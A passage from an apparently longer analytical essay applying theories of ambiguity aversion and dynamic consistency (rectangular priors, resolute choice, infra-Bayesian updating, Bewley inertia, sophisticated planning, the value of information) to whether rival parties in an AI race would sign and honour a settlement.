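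Within those limits, the party can use a smaller rectangular set, and its choice of set affects whether it signs. If it built the set from values of a between 0.3 and 5/12, rather than between 1/4 and 5/12, it would value the settlement at about 0.61 and racing at 0.58, so it would sign and then honour the deal. But any range centred on 1/3, however narrow, would lead it to refuse. Riedel and colleagues also object to always using the full enlargement. A party that did so would treat firm evidence that an existing method has a 1/3 chance the same as evidence that the chance is between 0.26 and 0.43.

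### News in an unexpected order

A rectangular set protects a party's plans only against news included in the party's event tree. If the party in the three-outcome example expected no announcement, it would have no reason to enlarge its set. It would sign, then leave if an intelligence report revealed that a decisive system was coming, though it would still be consistent in Hill's sense.

Preparing for one announcement can also lead the party to reverse its plans after a different one. If the first news is instead whether an existing method decides the race, the original three-outcome set is already rectangular for that news, because the chance of an existing method is known and the only uncertainty comes afterwards. Enlarging the set removes this property, as Epstein and Schneider point out for the equivalent sets in the urn, so the party's ranking of some pair of options would reverse.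 The party cannot prepare for every possible order of news without acting as though every event had a definite probability, as Epstein and Le Breton's result implies.

The order is easy to get wrong when the news is an inspection report. Analysts often start with the truth, for example by putting the chance that a rival is ahead between 0.3 and 0.7 and assuming that inspectors will report correctly 80 percent of the time. That set of beliefs would be rectangular if the party learned the truth before reading the report, but it is not rectangular when the party reads the report first, as it will here. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term "rectangular" can mislead for this reason.

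Full Bayesian updating protects a guaranteed share regardless of the party's foresight or whether its set of priors is rectangular. So a party that worries about surprises can protect itself better through the terms of the settlement than through its own beliefs.

### When each side receives different news

Rectangular sets of beliefs are harder to arrange when several parties learn different things. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) begins with a two-player game. The second player is almost sure what the first will do, but allows a small probability ε of something else. If the second player could commit in advance, it would choose a particular action for certain. But once it learns that its turn has come, it chooses that action with a probability of only 1/102, if ε is greater than 1/102 (about 1 percent). Enlarging the second player's set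 of beliefs removes the conflict, and the player then plans on 1/102 from the start.

Aryal and Stauber then add a third player who receives different news. They require the second and third players to have the same beliefs about the first, and the third player's beliefs about the other two to be independent of each other. If the shared beliefs are rectangular for the second player's news, the third player's overall beliefs are not rectangular for its own news. With some payoffs, the third player then reverses its plan. Two signatories to an AI settlement could face this problem if they shared an assessment of an outside developer but learned about its progress through different channels. They could avoid it by holding different beliefs about the developer, though that might make the settlement harder to negotiate.

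Ellis, in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, reaches a stronger conclusion about games in which each player has private information about itself. He assumes that before receiving this information, the players differ only in how they value outcomes. If each player keeps to its plans after receiving its information and ignores outcomes that are no longer possible, then all of them treat their uncertainty about one another as expected-utility maximisers would. For rivals who each know only their own AI capabilities, this would remove the aversion to unknown odds that made a settlement attractive. However, the assumption that the players start with the same beliefs is demanding, and rival governments may well not meet it.

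### Beyond the worst-case rule

Other models of ambiguity aversion need conditions similar to rectangularity. In the *smooth ambiguity* model, a party weights its priors, calculates the expected utility under each, applies a curve that penalises low values, and takes the weighted average of the results. Savochkin and colleagues apply this to Ellsberg's urn, with a player who treats every mixture of the two unknown colours as equally likely. Before any news, the player values a $100 bet with known odds at 4.21 and one with unknown odds at 4.17. After learning that the ball is not one of the unknown colours, the player values the same bets at 3.69 and 3.98, so the preference reverses as it did in the three-outcome example.

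Under some technical conditions, they found that such a party can avoid reversals in only three cases: there is no ambiguity about the news, there is no ambiguity after the news, or the penalty curve is exponential and the party's beliefs meet a complicated condition resembling rectangularity. In 2009, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji had already built a recursive version of the model. It applies the smooth rule at each stage and works backwards, as Epstein and Schneider do with the worst-case rule.

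*Variational preferences* replace the sharp boundary of a set of priors with a cost. The party values an option at the minimum, over all priors p, of E_p[u] + c(p), where c(p) is high for implausible priors. The worst-case rule is the special case in which c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, explain the condition for consistency by imagining a malevolent opponent who pays c(p) to choose the probabilities. Leaving out discounting, the condition is

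c(q) = min over p of [c(p) + Σ q(G) c_G(q_G)]

The minimum is over priors p that give each piece of news G the same probability as q does. Here q_G is q updated on G, and c_G is the penalty for choosing probabilities after G. The condition means the opponent cannot lower the total penalty by choosing one prior today and switching to another after the news. With a set of priors, the condition reduces to rectangularity.

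*Multiplier preferences*, a well-known model that economists use to design policies robust to modelling errors, meet the condition. The party has a single reference prior, and the penalty on any other prior rises with its distance from the reference. But the model does not help explain why a party would sign a settlement with known odds. If the reference prior gave each outcome in the three-outcome example a 1/3 chance, the party would value the settlement and the race equally, because it attaches no special value to knowing the odds. *Mean-variance preferences*, which investors use to trade expected return against variability, do not meet the condition.

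Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, derived a general condition that covers all of these cases for parties with two properties. The first is that a plan with a better stream of payoffs in every state of the world is a better plan. The second is that the party can value plans recursively, as in Epstein and Schneider's formula. Leaving out discounting, their *generalised rectangularity* is

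I₀(f) = I₁(s ↦ I_s(f))

I₀(f) is the sure amount the party considers as good as plan f before the news, and I_s(f) is the corresponding amount after news s. I₁ combines these later amounts into a value today. Valuing the whole plan at once must give the same value as valuing it in these two steps. With a single prior, this is the rule that the average of the updated averages equals the original average. If the party learns over time, there is one such equation for each history it might observe.

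The two properties also imply that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome raises the value of a plan by that amount. The party's ambiguity aversion therefore cannot depend on how well off it is. This excludes, for example, a government that worries less about unknown odds once a settlement has made it rich. If the party also values hedging, as the party in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does, only variational preferences remain. Marinacci and colleagues point out that a theorist who wants to work recursively and let ambiguity aversion vary with wealth has to weaken the first property.

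Their result also suggests a way to test for dynamic consistency before any news arrives. A researcher uses a person's choices to estimate their tastes, how they discount the future, and I₀, then checks whether any I₁ solves the equation. If one does, the person's preferences are dynamically consistent.

Two questions asked before signing could show a partner that the party in the three-outcome example was liable to reverse its plans. The first is whether it prefers the settlement or the race when both pay 1 if nobody builds a decisive system. The second is which it prefers when both pay 0 in that event. The party would choose the settlement first and the race second, and no I₁ can produce both answers. However, a party that wanted the deal would have a reason to lie in answer to the second question.

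## Can a party bind itself by taking its earlier plan into account?

An ambiguity-averse party can also keep its plans without rearranging its beliefs in advance, by letting the plan influence what it does after the news. The party then gives up consequentialism, because its choice depends on more than what can still happen. But it can sign and later honour the three-outcome settlement, which it might refuse if it had rectangular beliefs.

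### Resolute choice

A *resolute* party carries out its plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently were it seeing the remaining options for the first time. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in a 1990 book. A year earlier, Machina had argued that some people's preferences about what they get in one event depend on what they would get in another, and that this should remain so after they learn that the other event did not happen.

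Hanany and Klibanoff describe the rule that Machina proposed for known odds and later extended, with Schmeidler, to unknown odds. Let g be the party's plan and E the news. After E, the party prefers f to h exactly when, before the news, it preferred "f if E happens, otherwise g" to "h if E happens, otherwise g". In the three-outcome example, the plan yields 1 if nobody builds a decisive system. The party therefore fills in 1 for that case, as it does under maximum likelihood updating, and keeps the settlement.

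The rule prevents reversals by making the party repeat its old comparison. But the party's new preferences often do not correspond to a worst case over any set of estimates for the remaining outcomes, so it is hard to say what the party now believes.

### Keeping the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted a party that uses the worst-case rule before the news to go on using it afterwards, with Bayes' rule applied to some of its original priors. Their axiom of dynamic consistency asks for less than most versions do. Let B be the set of plans available at the start. Then:

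If f is in B and yields the same as g whenever E does not happen, the party must find g at least as good as f after E.

Someone who divides a fixed budget among several bets will wish, once one of them has won, that they had put everything on it. The axiom allows for this wish because it restricts f to alternatives that differ from the plan only after the news that arrived.

Many rules satisfy the axiom. The one that keeps the most priors works as follows.

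1. Find the priors under which g does at least as well after the news as every alternative of this kind.
2. Update them by Bayes' rule, and find the lowest value that any of them gives to g.
3. Keep every prior in the original set that gives g at least this value after the news.

In the three-outcome example, honouring the settlement is at least as good as racing when a, the chance of a new method, is at least 1/3. The party therefore keeps the values of a from 1/3 to 5/12. After the news, these values give a chance of between 4/9 and 1/2 that an existing method will decide the race. In the worst case, the settlement is worth 1/2 and racing is worth 4/9, so the party honours the settlement.

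The table applies the same steps to the earlier examples. In the unreliable-report example, r is the chance that the report is correct.

| Settlement | News | Priors kept | Honouring | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | good news | all | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Three-outcome | a system is coming | a from 1/3 to 5/12 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Existing-method | a system is coming | a from 1/4 to 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
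| Unreliable report | favourable | r from 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unreliable report | unfavourable | r from 0.3 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The party keeps all four settlements, which no consequentialist rule could do. The ties in the last two rows are enough to satisfy the axiom, and a party that wanted a clear margin could drop a few more priors. But the rule binds the party only to its own plan, so a party that planned to leave its partner on good news would still do so.

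The drawback is that the party's estimates now depend on what it had planned to do, which would look like wishful thinking to an outsider. After the same announcement, it concludes that a new method is at least as likely as an existing one if it holds the three-outcome settlement, but no more likely if it holds the existing-method settlement. It also rules out the possibility that a source is right less than 45 percent of the time after a favourable report, or more than 55 percent of the time after an unfavourable one.

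Even offers the party turned down can affect which values of a it must drop. Suppose it could also have chosen a compromise paying 19/36 (about 0.53) if a decisive system is coming and 1 if none is. Before the news, the compromise is worth about 0.65 in the worst case, less than the settlement's 2/3, so the party rejects it. After the news, the compromise would beat a settlement worth only 1/2. To keep its plan, the party must now also drop the values of a between 1/3 and about 0.37. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no rule of their kind can satisfy the axiom while ignoring which options were available. To predict the party's behaviour, a partner would therefore need to know what other options it had when it signed.

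These rules have an advantage over rectangular sets because the party does not have to fix the order of announcements in advance. They apply to any news to which every prior assigned positive probability. If the party's set is rectangular for the news that arrives, the rule above keeps every prior and coincides with full Bayesian updating. However, the party cannot always preserve its ranking of the plans it did not choose. If the settlement collapsed for some other reason, the party might no longer prefer its original second choice to the other remaining plans.

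Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, extended the approach to nearly all models of ambiguity aversion, including the smooth and variational ones and models based on regret. In the smooth model the party drops no priors and changes their weights instead. The new weight of a prior p is proportional to

(old weight) × p(E) × φ′(value of g under p before the news) / φ′(value of g under p after the news)

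where φ′ is the slope of the curve that penalises low values. The first two factors are ordinary Bayesian updating. The last one raises the weight of priors under which the news was good for the plan.

Their numerical example uses Ellsberg's urn, with two equally weighted mixtures, one with few red balls and the other with many. After the player learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule alone would give the first mixture a weight of 0.417. The correction raises this weight to 0.459 for a player who had planned to bet on black and lowers it to 0.376 for one who had planned to bet on red or yellow. Both players keep their bets, and the order in which news arrives does not affect the result.

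### What the party would have to believe

A consistent plan may still be hard to defend once the evidence is in. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, offer a way to check whether it can be defended. They treat a worst-case plan as a move in a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities. The opponent's best choice is a *least favourable prior*, and the party's plan is also optimal for someone who holds that prior alone. Since a party with a single prior never reverses its plans, the original plan always remains optimal after the least favourable prior is updated by Bayes' rule. In the three-outcome example, every value of a from 1/3 to 5/12 is least favourable, the same range that Hanany and Klibanoff's party keeps, though the two approaches need not agree in general.

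Lim and Park then ask whether anyone could take the updated prior seriously. Their main example is a doctor who chooses between two treatments by *minimax regret*, which means minimising the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. Of 1,000 patients on the first treatment, 550 recovered. Of 100 on the second, 99 recovered. The rule that was optimal in advance compares how far each group's recoveries exceeded half its size. The excess is 50 for the first group and 49 for the second, so the doctor must choose the first treatment. Every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023, but the difference estimated from the data is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02. Lim and Park doubt that anyone would still follow the rule unless some outside force held them to it.

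The example is extreme, because the model assigns patients by fair coin flips, which would practically never split them 1,000 to 100. But Lim and Park also simulated samples with random assignment and found a non-negligible chance that the rule would choose the first treatment when a standard test favoured the second, especially when recovery rates were close to 0 or 1.

The three-outcome settlement passes this check fairly easily. The party has to act as though a new method is at least as likely as an existing one to decide the race, which it took seriously as a possibility from the start and which the announcement did not refute. The check would be harder to pass if the party's original range allowed almost anything, because its worst-case plan could then rest on beliefs that later evidence made absurd.

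### Carrying along what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, traces it to Kosoy's research agenda. Because a learning system cannot exactly model a world that contains itself and other systems just as complex, an infra-Bayesian system uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. It plans for the worst in whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it still assigns probabilities to the hypotheses, so it is not pessimistic about everything.

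For each prior p, the system stores two things after news E. The first is the probability that p gave to each outcome that is still possible, without rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. The second is a number b, the utility that p expected from the outcomes that did not happen, given the plan. An option f is then worth

min over p in C of [Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + b_p]

where the sum runs over the outcomes s that are still possible. The table shows the calculation for the two ends of the range in the three-outcome example, after the news that a system is coming.

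| Chance of a new method (a) | Weight on existing method | Weight on new method | Carried utility (b) | Settlement | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 5/12 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 7/12 |

The worst cases are 2/3 and 7/12, as they were before the news, so the system honours the settlement.

An updated set of ordinary probabilities would not be enough to keep the system in the settlement. If it rescaled the weights and discarded b, it would be using full Bayesian updating and would leave. If it discarded b but did not rescale the weights, the settlement would be worth 1/4 and racing 1/3, so it would also leave. A prior that gave the news a low probability would then tend to look like the worst case just because its weights were small. The number b corrects for this by recording the payoff expected under the same prior if the news had been different.

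The resulting choices are the same as under Machina's rule, but infra-Bayesianism has an advantage in how it represents the party's beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff use a set of probabilities, and must use the plan to determine which ones to keep. Infra-Bayesianism uses a larger class of objects, in which each set of weights has its own b. Updating one of these objects produces another of the same kind, so the process can be repeated as more news arrives.

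This kind of updating is closely related to *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A standard test case is *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After tails, an agent that ignores the heads branch refuses because paying would only lose it $10, while an agent that still counts the value of that branch can pay.

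The theory represents a predictor by listing every policy the predictor might have assumed and adding a rule that the agent gets a perfect outcome if it ever departs from the assumed policy. Because the agent plans for the worst, it disregards those perfect outcomes and acts as though the predictor is right. This works less well when a wrong prediction leaves the agent no chance to disprove it. In one such case, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver expects the traveller to pay afterwards. A rival that stops racing only if it expects the other side to honour the settlement is in a similar position. The theory can describe such cases directly, but in a form harder to turn into a practical algorithm.

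### Staying unless every prior favours leaving

A party can also let history matter without weighing lost outcomes at all. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a person with many priors may simply be unable to compare some options. Beissner and Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, apply his model to traders in a financial market. A trader prefers x to y only if

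E_p[u(x)] > E_p[u(y)] for every p in C

If one option is better under some priors and worse under others, the trader prefers neither. The trader might then switch between plans for no reason, so Bewley added *inertia*, the assumption that people leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior.

Once a party of this kind has signed, the settlement is the status quo. In the three-outcome example, after the news that a decisive system is coming, racing is still better under some priors and worse under others, so the party stays. It stays in the unreliable-report settlement for the same reason. If racing were better under every prior after some piece of news, leaving would be a planned exit, by the same reasoning as in the guaranteed-share proof. Full Bayesian updating therefore protects every settlement for this party, not only those with a guaranteed share.

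Maximum likelihood updating does not take the party's earlier plan into account, and the party would leave the equal-share settlement after good news, as it does under the worst-case rule. Beissner and Zierhut found economies in which traders who update this way abandon their plans in every equilibrium. This can leave everyone worse off, even when the market offers every trade they need.

A drawback of full Bayesian updating is that news can make a party unsure of odds it used to know, such as the chance that the three-outcome settlement will pay. Beissner and Zierhut proved that no rule based on Bayes' law can always prevent both this uncertainty and broken plans. The two aims conflict when an event with known odds partly overlaps an event that the party might learn about. The event in which this settlement pays has such an overlap.

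A more practical difficulty is getting such a party to sign. Before there is a settlement, racing is the status quo. A party that puts its chance of winning between 30 and 60 percent would sign for a half share under the worst-case rule, but a Bewley party would not, because some of its priors favour the race. It would refuse the three-outcome settlement for the same reason. The inertia that would keep this party in a settlement would also make it hard to recruit.

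### Is it irrational to weigh what can no longer happen?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of their 2009 article *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that nobody should want to be consistent if it requires this. They consider a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its implications. They say Ellsberg's choices look reasonable in isolation but would embarrass people who saw what those choices imply when information arrives over time.

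Their example about sunk costs translates easily to a settlement. Suppose a party must choose between a claim on what existing methods produce and a claim on what new methods produce. Before choosing, it can buy a cheap insurance policy that pays 1 if nobody builds a decisive system. If it buys the policy, its best plan is to take the claim on new methods, because the two together give it a known 2/3 chance of being paid. If it doesn't, its best plan is to take the claim on existing methods, which gives it a known 1/3 chance. The party then learns that a decisive system is coming. The policy is now worthless, the money spent on it is gone, and the same two claims are available whether or not the party bought it. Yet a party that keeps to its plan takes the claim on new methods if it bought the policy and the claim on existing methods if it did not.

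Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the purchase would even affect the party's estimates of which method will win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this a misuse of the word "belief". They argue that economists separate tastes from beliefs because only facts should change beliefs.

Hanany and Klibanoff defend their rules as the ones a party would choose if it had to adopt a rule in advance, because from that standpoint the rules give the party the most it can get. Critics can answer that the party no longer occupies that standpoint. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism point out that ordinary Bayesians face a similar question, since their priors are subjective too and they still let earlier beliefs govern later ones. The parallel is imperfect, because a Bayesian who follows the old prior never has to consider outcomes that have become impossible.

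*Economics and Philosophy* (2009) devoted a special issue to the dispute. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replied that the strange implications reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. For example, a person may turn down free information that they consider useful in order to avoid a later choice that they would not endorse now. This reply defends ambiguity aversion but not resolute choice, since Siniscalchi's approach lets preferences change.

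In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) conceded that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He proposed that a rational person should aim for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity. But he argued that robust choice legitimately depends on context and can violate standard consistency requirements. If he is right, a party's later choice is not defective merely because it depends on which options the party had, though this does not show that the party should honour its old plans.

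The critics' alternative explanation of Ellsberg's choices is also relevant to an AI race. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and then wrongly apply the habit to an urn. They regard the caution as rational when an opponent really can do this. A rival in a race has many ways to manipulate the odds, so a signatory's caution is easier to justify than an urn player's. But the risk of manipulation does not justify ignoring a sunk cost in one case and acting on it in another.

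The objection is strongest against a party acting alone. A signatory has a reason to keep the plan that an insurance buyer lacks, since its partner stopped racing because of the plan. But this reason comes from the promise, and a consequentialist party could also recognise it by counting the breach itself as a bad consequence.

### When leaders change

These theories treat the party that signs the settlement and the party that learns who is ahead as one person with the same tastes, so they don't model an organisation whose leaders change. A new government could leave the settlement because it cared more about dominance than its predecessor did, and that would not be a reversal in the sense used here.

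Suppose the new leaders do share the old ones' aims. In the three-outcome example, the original leaders gain 1/12 by making sure the organisation keeps its plan. Leaders who take office after the news see only a loss from keeping it, because full Bayesian updating would put racing ahead by 1/63. That loss might be too small to outweigh much political or legal inconvenience. But with the widest possible range of estimates, both figures rise to 1/3, and the new leaders would have a strong motive to ask why a predecessor's plan should bind them.

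To apply Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, an organisation would also have to record its plan, its original range of estimates and the serious alternatives it rejected. Its analysts would then have to set aside estimates they still considered plausible because those estimates counted against the plan. Analysts who rebuilt the range from fresh data, as in Yan's example, would erase part of the record. Publishing a rule does not guarantee that anyone will follow it. Lim and Park give the example of a drug regulator that announces its conditions for approval, receives trial data that meet them, and rejects the drug anyway.

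Bewley's inertia is much easier for a successor to follow. The new leaders must accept that the settlement is in force and that the case for leaving has to hold under every estimate in the range, but they need not reconstruct what their predecessors hoped for or feared. A company could write this rule into its procedures by requiring unanimous advice from a standing panel of forecasters before it withdrew. The weakness is that leaders who wanted to leave could appoint forecasters who agreed with them.

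An infra-Bayesian AI system would avoid some of these problems, because its designers could build the carried utilities into the way it updates. If such a system advised a government on whether to honour a settlement, it would still count the outcomes that had not happened, even after everyone who negotiated the deal had left office. Their successors, however, could overrule or replace it.

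## What does a party do if it foresees its own change of mind?

A party that would abandon its plan after some news may or may not foresee this. A *naive* party assumes that its present preferences will last, so it signs a settlement and is surprised when it later leaves. A *sophisticated* party predicts how it will rank its options after each piece of news and considers this before signing. The two can have the same priors and update them in the same way. Unlike either of them, a *resolute* party would keep its plan. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) sorts experimental subjects into these three types.

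The distinction goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which is about saving and involves no uncertainty. Someone who gives extra weight to the immediate future may resolve to start saving next month, then make the same resolution a month later. People who never notice this pattern become spendthrifts, but those who do have two strategies. One is *precommitment*, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, even if they lose something by it. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. The other is *consistent planning*, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

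### Planning around later choices

The passage of time changes preferences in Strotz's theory, whereas news changes them here. Siniscalchi adapted consistent planning to this case. The party works backwards:

1. At each final decision, it predicts what it will choose, given the preferences it will have by then.
2. It rules out every plan that requires a different choice.
3. It moves back one decision, ranks the remaining plans by the preferences it will have at that point, and repeats the process until it reaches the present.

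Working backwards with rectangular beliefs requires the party's set of priors to have a particular structure. Consistent planning works with any set of priors, because it changes only which plans the party treats as available.

In the three-outcome example, a party that uses full Bayesian updating knows it will race if a decisive system is coming. It therefore cannot count on honouring the settlement, which is worth 2/3. If it signs, it will get the payoffs of racing, which are worth 7/12.

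Suppose negotiators also offer a smaller settlement, which pays 0.5 if either method produces a decisive system and 1 if nobody builds one.

| Option | Value before the news, if kept | Value after news that a system is coming | What the party then does | Value to a sophisticated party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full settlement | 0.667 | 0.429 | races | 0.583 |
| Smaller settlement | 0.625 | 0.500 | honours | 0.625 |
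| Racing | 0.583 | 0.444 | races | 0.583 |

A naive party signs the full settlement and later breaks it, while a sophisticated party signs the smaller one and keeps it, because after the news a sure 0.5 is better than racing. The sophisticated party does better by the standard both types held at the start, and its partner gets a lasting agreement. The person in Siniscalchi's main example similarly takes a modest safe bet over one that would be worth more if they could trust themselves to follow through.

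If the party will be exactly indifferent between two options, consistent planning assumes that it will take the one it prefers at the decision just before. In the unreliable-report example, the settlement's worst-case chance of paying is about 0.344 after either report. If leaving were worth exactly that much, consistent planning would predict that the party stays, and signing would be worth 0.55. If leaving were worth slightly more, the party would leave, and signing would be worth only about 0.344. Because such a small difference changes the prediction, a partner would be unwise to rely on it.

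Siniscalchi keeps the rule for ties separate from the definition of sophistication because, under conditions that almost all standard models meet, a single axiom covering both would imply a version of the sure-thing principle and so rule out Ellsberg's choices.

Siniscalchi also showed that an observer can identify a sophisticated party before any news arrives. If a party would rather be bound to the full settlement than race, but considers a settlement it can leave no better than racing, it must expect to leave. A naive party would value the two settlements equally. A negotiator could therefore ask what the party would give up for a clause that bound only itself. The answer would show whether the party is sophisticated only if the clause did not affect what the partner did, since even a naive party might give something up to reassure a partner.

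### The price of commitment

In the unreliable-report example, a sophisticated party foresees that it will leave the deal whatever the report contains, so it values signing at 0.5, the payoff from leaving. A binding deal would be worth 0.55, so the party would sacrifice up to 0.05 to make the deal binding, or the same amount to avoid the report. It would not sacrifice anything more to have both, since either one would keep it in the deal.

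If signing costs nothing, a sophisticated party is indifferent between signing and refusing. The table assumes that negotiating and signing cost 0.02.

| Party and circumstances | Decision | What follows | Value before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, free to leave | signs | leaves after either report | 0.48, though it expects 0.53 |
| Sophisticated, free to leave | refuses | no settlement | 0.50 |
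| Sophisticated, bound | signs | stays | 0.53 |
| Sophisticated, no report | signs | stays | 0.53 |

An exit penalty can replace a binding deal if it is large enough. After either report, leaving is better than staying by about 0.156, so any larger penalty would keep the party in the settlement, and the party would never have to pay it. A smaller penalty would be worse than none, because the party would still leave and would have to pay it. With a penalty of 0.1, the party would end up with only 0.4, so a sophisticated party would refuse to sign even if signing were free.

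In the three-outcome example, a penalty of just over 1/63, or about 0.016, would secure a gain of 1/12, or about 0.083. The penalty has to outweigh the temptation to leave after the news, and that temptation may be much larger or smaller than the amount the party would pay beforehand to be bound.

A sophisticated party may also sign a settlement that it expects to leave, even though it now wants to stay. In Yan's example, the party prefers to honour the settlement whatever an assessment finds, a plan worth 0.3. But if it knows that its analysts will rebuild their range of estimates, it can foresee that it will race after a favourable assessment, which lowers the value of signing to 0.286. It still signs, because racing from the start would be much worse. Yan calls the loss from rebuilding the range, here 0.014, the "Price of Relearning". It is the most the party would give up to prevent the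 rebuilding.

### Can free information be harmful?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it and updates by Bayes' rule. If V(f | E) is the expected utility of option f after evidence E, the theorem is

Σ P(E) × max over f of V(f | E) ≥ max over f of Σ P(E) × V(f | E)

where each sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence. On the left, the person chooses after seeing the evidence. On the right, they choose one option for every case. Someone who sees the evidence could still choose the same option in every case, so they cannot expect to do worse.

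*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one containing ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Taking the bet without more information has an expected value of 1. Someone who first learns which urn the coin chose can choose to bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected value to 1.5. The theorem counts evidence as "free" only if learning it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Learning who the murderer is in a detective novel would not be free, because it would spoil the book.

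The result changes if the mixture in each urn is unknown. Suppose each urn still holds ten marbles, with ten of each colour in total. The overall chance of black remains 1/2, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the player learns which urn the marble comes from, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. A player who uses the worst-case rule then refuses the bet and gets 0. If sophisticated, this player would pay up to 1 to avoid learning the urn. As Bradley and Steele note, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with sets of priors may effectively pay to avoid free evidence.

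Good's reasoning fails here because the player later makes a different choice from the one their earlier self would have made. Bradley and Steele explain this by imagining the player as a committee whose members each have a single prior. The same device works for the unreliable-report example. A member who is sure the source is right 70 percent of the time would stay after a favourable report and leave after an unfavourable one. A member who is sure it is right only 30 percent of the time would do the opposite. Each expects 0.625 from their own plan and would want the report if they alone could decide how to use it. But both know the committee will judge by the worst case and leave after either report, so they agree to refuse the report.

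Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite aversion to information as a reason to think that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. Bradley and Steele instead blame the decision rule. They defend having a set of priors, but would let a person reject an option only if some other option has higher expected utility under every prior. In the case of the unknown mixtures, this rule permits both betting and refusing once the person knows the urn. It sometimes permits people to pay to avoid free evidence, but Bradley and Steele proved that it never requires them to. After seeing the evidence, a person is always permitted to follow the recommendations of any one prior, and by Good's theorem, doing so is at least as good under that prior as deciding without the evidence. Refusing the evidence therefore cannot have higher expected utility under every prior.

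This is a defence of sets of priors, but not of the worst-case rule, which can require a person to avoid free evidence. It also doesn't offer a partner much security, because Bradley and Steele's rule permits both staying and leaving after either report in the unreliable-report example. The partner would still need the party to have something like Bewley's inertia, which favours the status quo when the priors disagree.

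One of Siniscalchi's examples, simplified here with specific numbers, shows how much the value of information can depend on commitment. A person wins a prize worth 1 by correctly guessing whether A or B is true. The chance of A could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95, so either guess is worth 0.05 in the worst case. Before guessing, the person can see a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the chance of A. If they could commit to following it, they would have a 0.9 chance of winning.

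Without commitment, they will bet against the signal. When it points to A, under one of their priors that signal appears only by mistake, so guessing A is worth 0 in the worst case, while guessing B is worth about 0.05. The reverse holds when it points to B. Always guessing against the signal gives a 0.1 chance of winning, which is better than having no signal. The information is worth 0.85 with commitment and 0.05 without it. So foreseeing a change of mind can destroy most of the value of information, though it doesn't always make information harmful.

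A party with a single prior may also have reason to refuse information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. If they are not certain, rationality can require them to reject free and relevant evidence. A government that doubted how its successors would interpret a capability report might therefore have reason to refuse the report, even if it were indifferent to ambiguity.

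### Enforcement, ignorance and refusal

These theories concern savings and bets, so applying them to an AI settlement requires inference. They suggest that a sophisticated party would want outside enforcement even if it trusted its partner completely, to protect itself from its own later choices. Companies can often get such enforcement from a court. States have no authority above them, but they could give a third party something valuable to hold, which they would forfeit if they left the settlement.

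Even so, a party might not want to bind itself completely. Strotz thought people precommit less often than his theory might suggest because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will pay to keep their options open. A government might want to be able to leave if its partner cheated, for example. The 0.05 that the party would pay in the unreliable-report example does not include the value of being able to leave for such reasons.

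A sophisticated party might also avoid learning about relative capabilities, such as by declining intelligence briefings or opposing inspections that would reveal who was ahead. This would be hard to sustain in an AI race, where companies publicly release models and benchmark results. The party could also miss evidence that its partner was cheating. And anyone who wanted the settlement to fail could exploit the party's weakness by supplying a report of doubtful accuracy, and in the example either report would be enough to make the settlement fail.

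If a party can neither bind itself nor avoid learning who is ahead, it may refuse to sign a settlement that it would like to see kept. Its rival could easily mistake this refusal for a desire to dominate. But the rival may be better off with the refusal. A naive party, which does not foresee its own change of mind, would sign the settlement and then break it after the next report, by which time the rival might have stopped racing in reliance on it.

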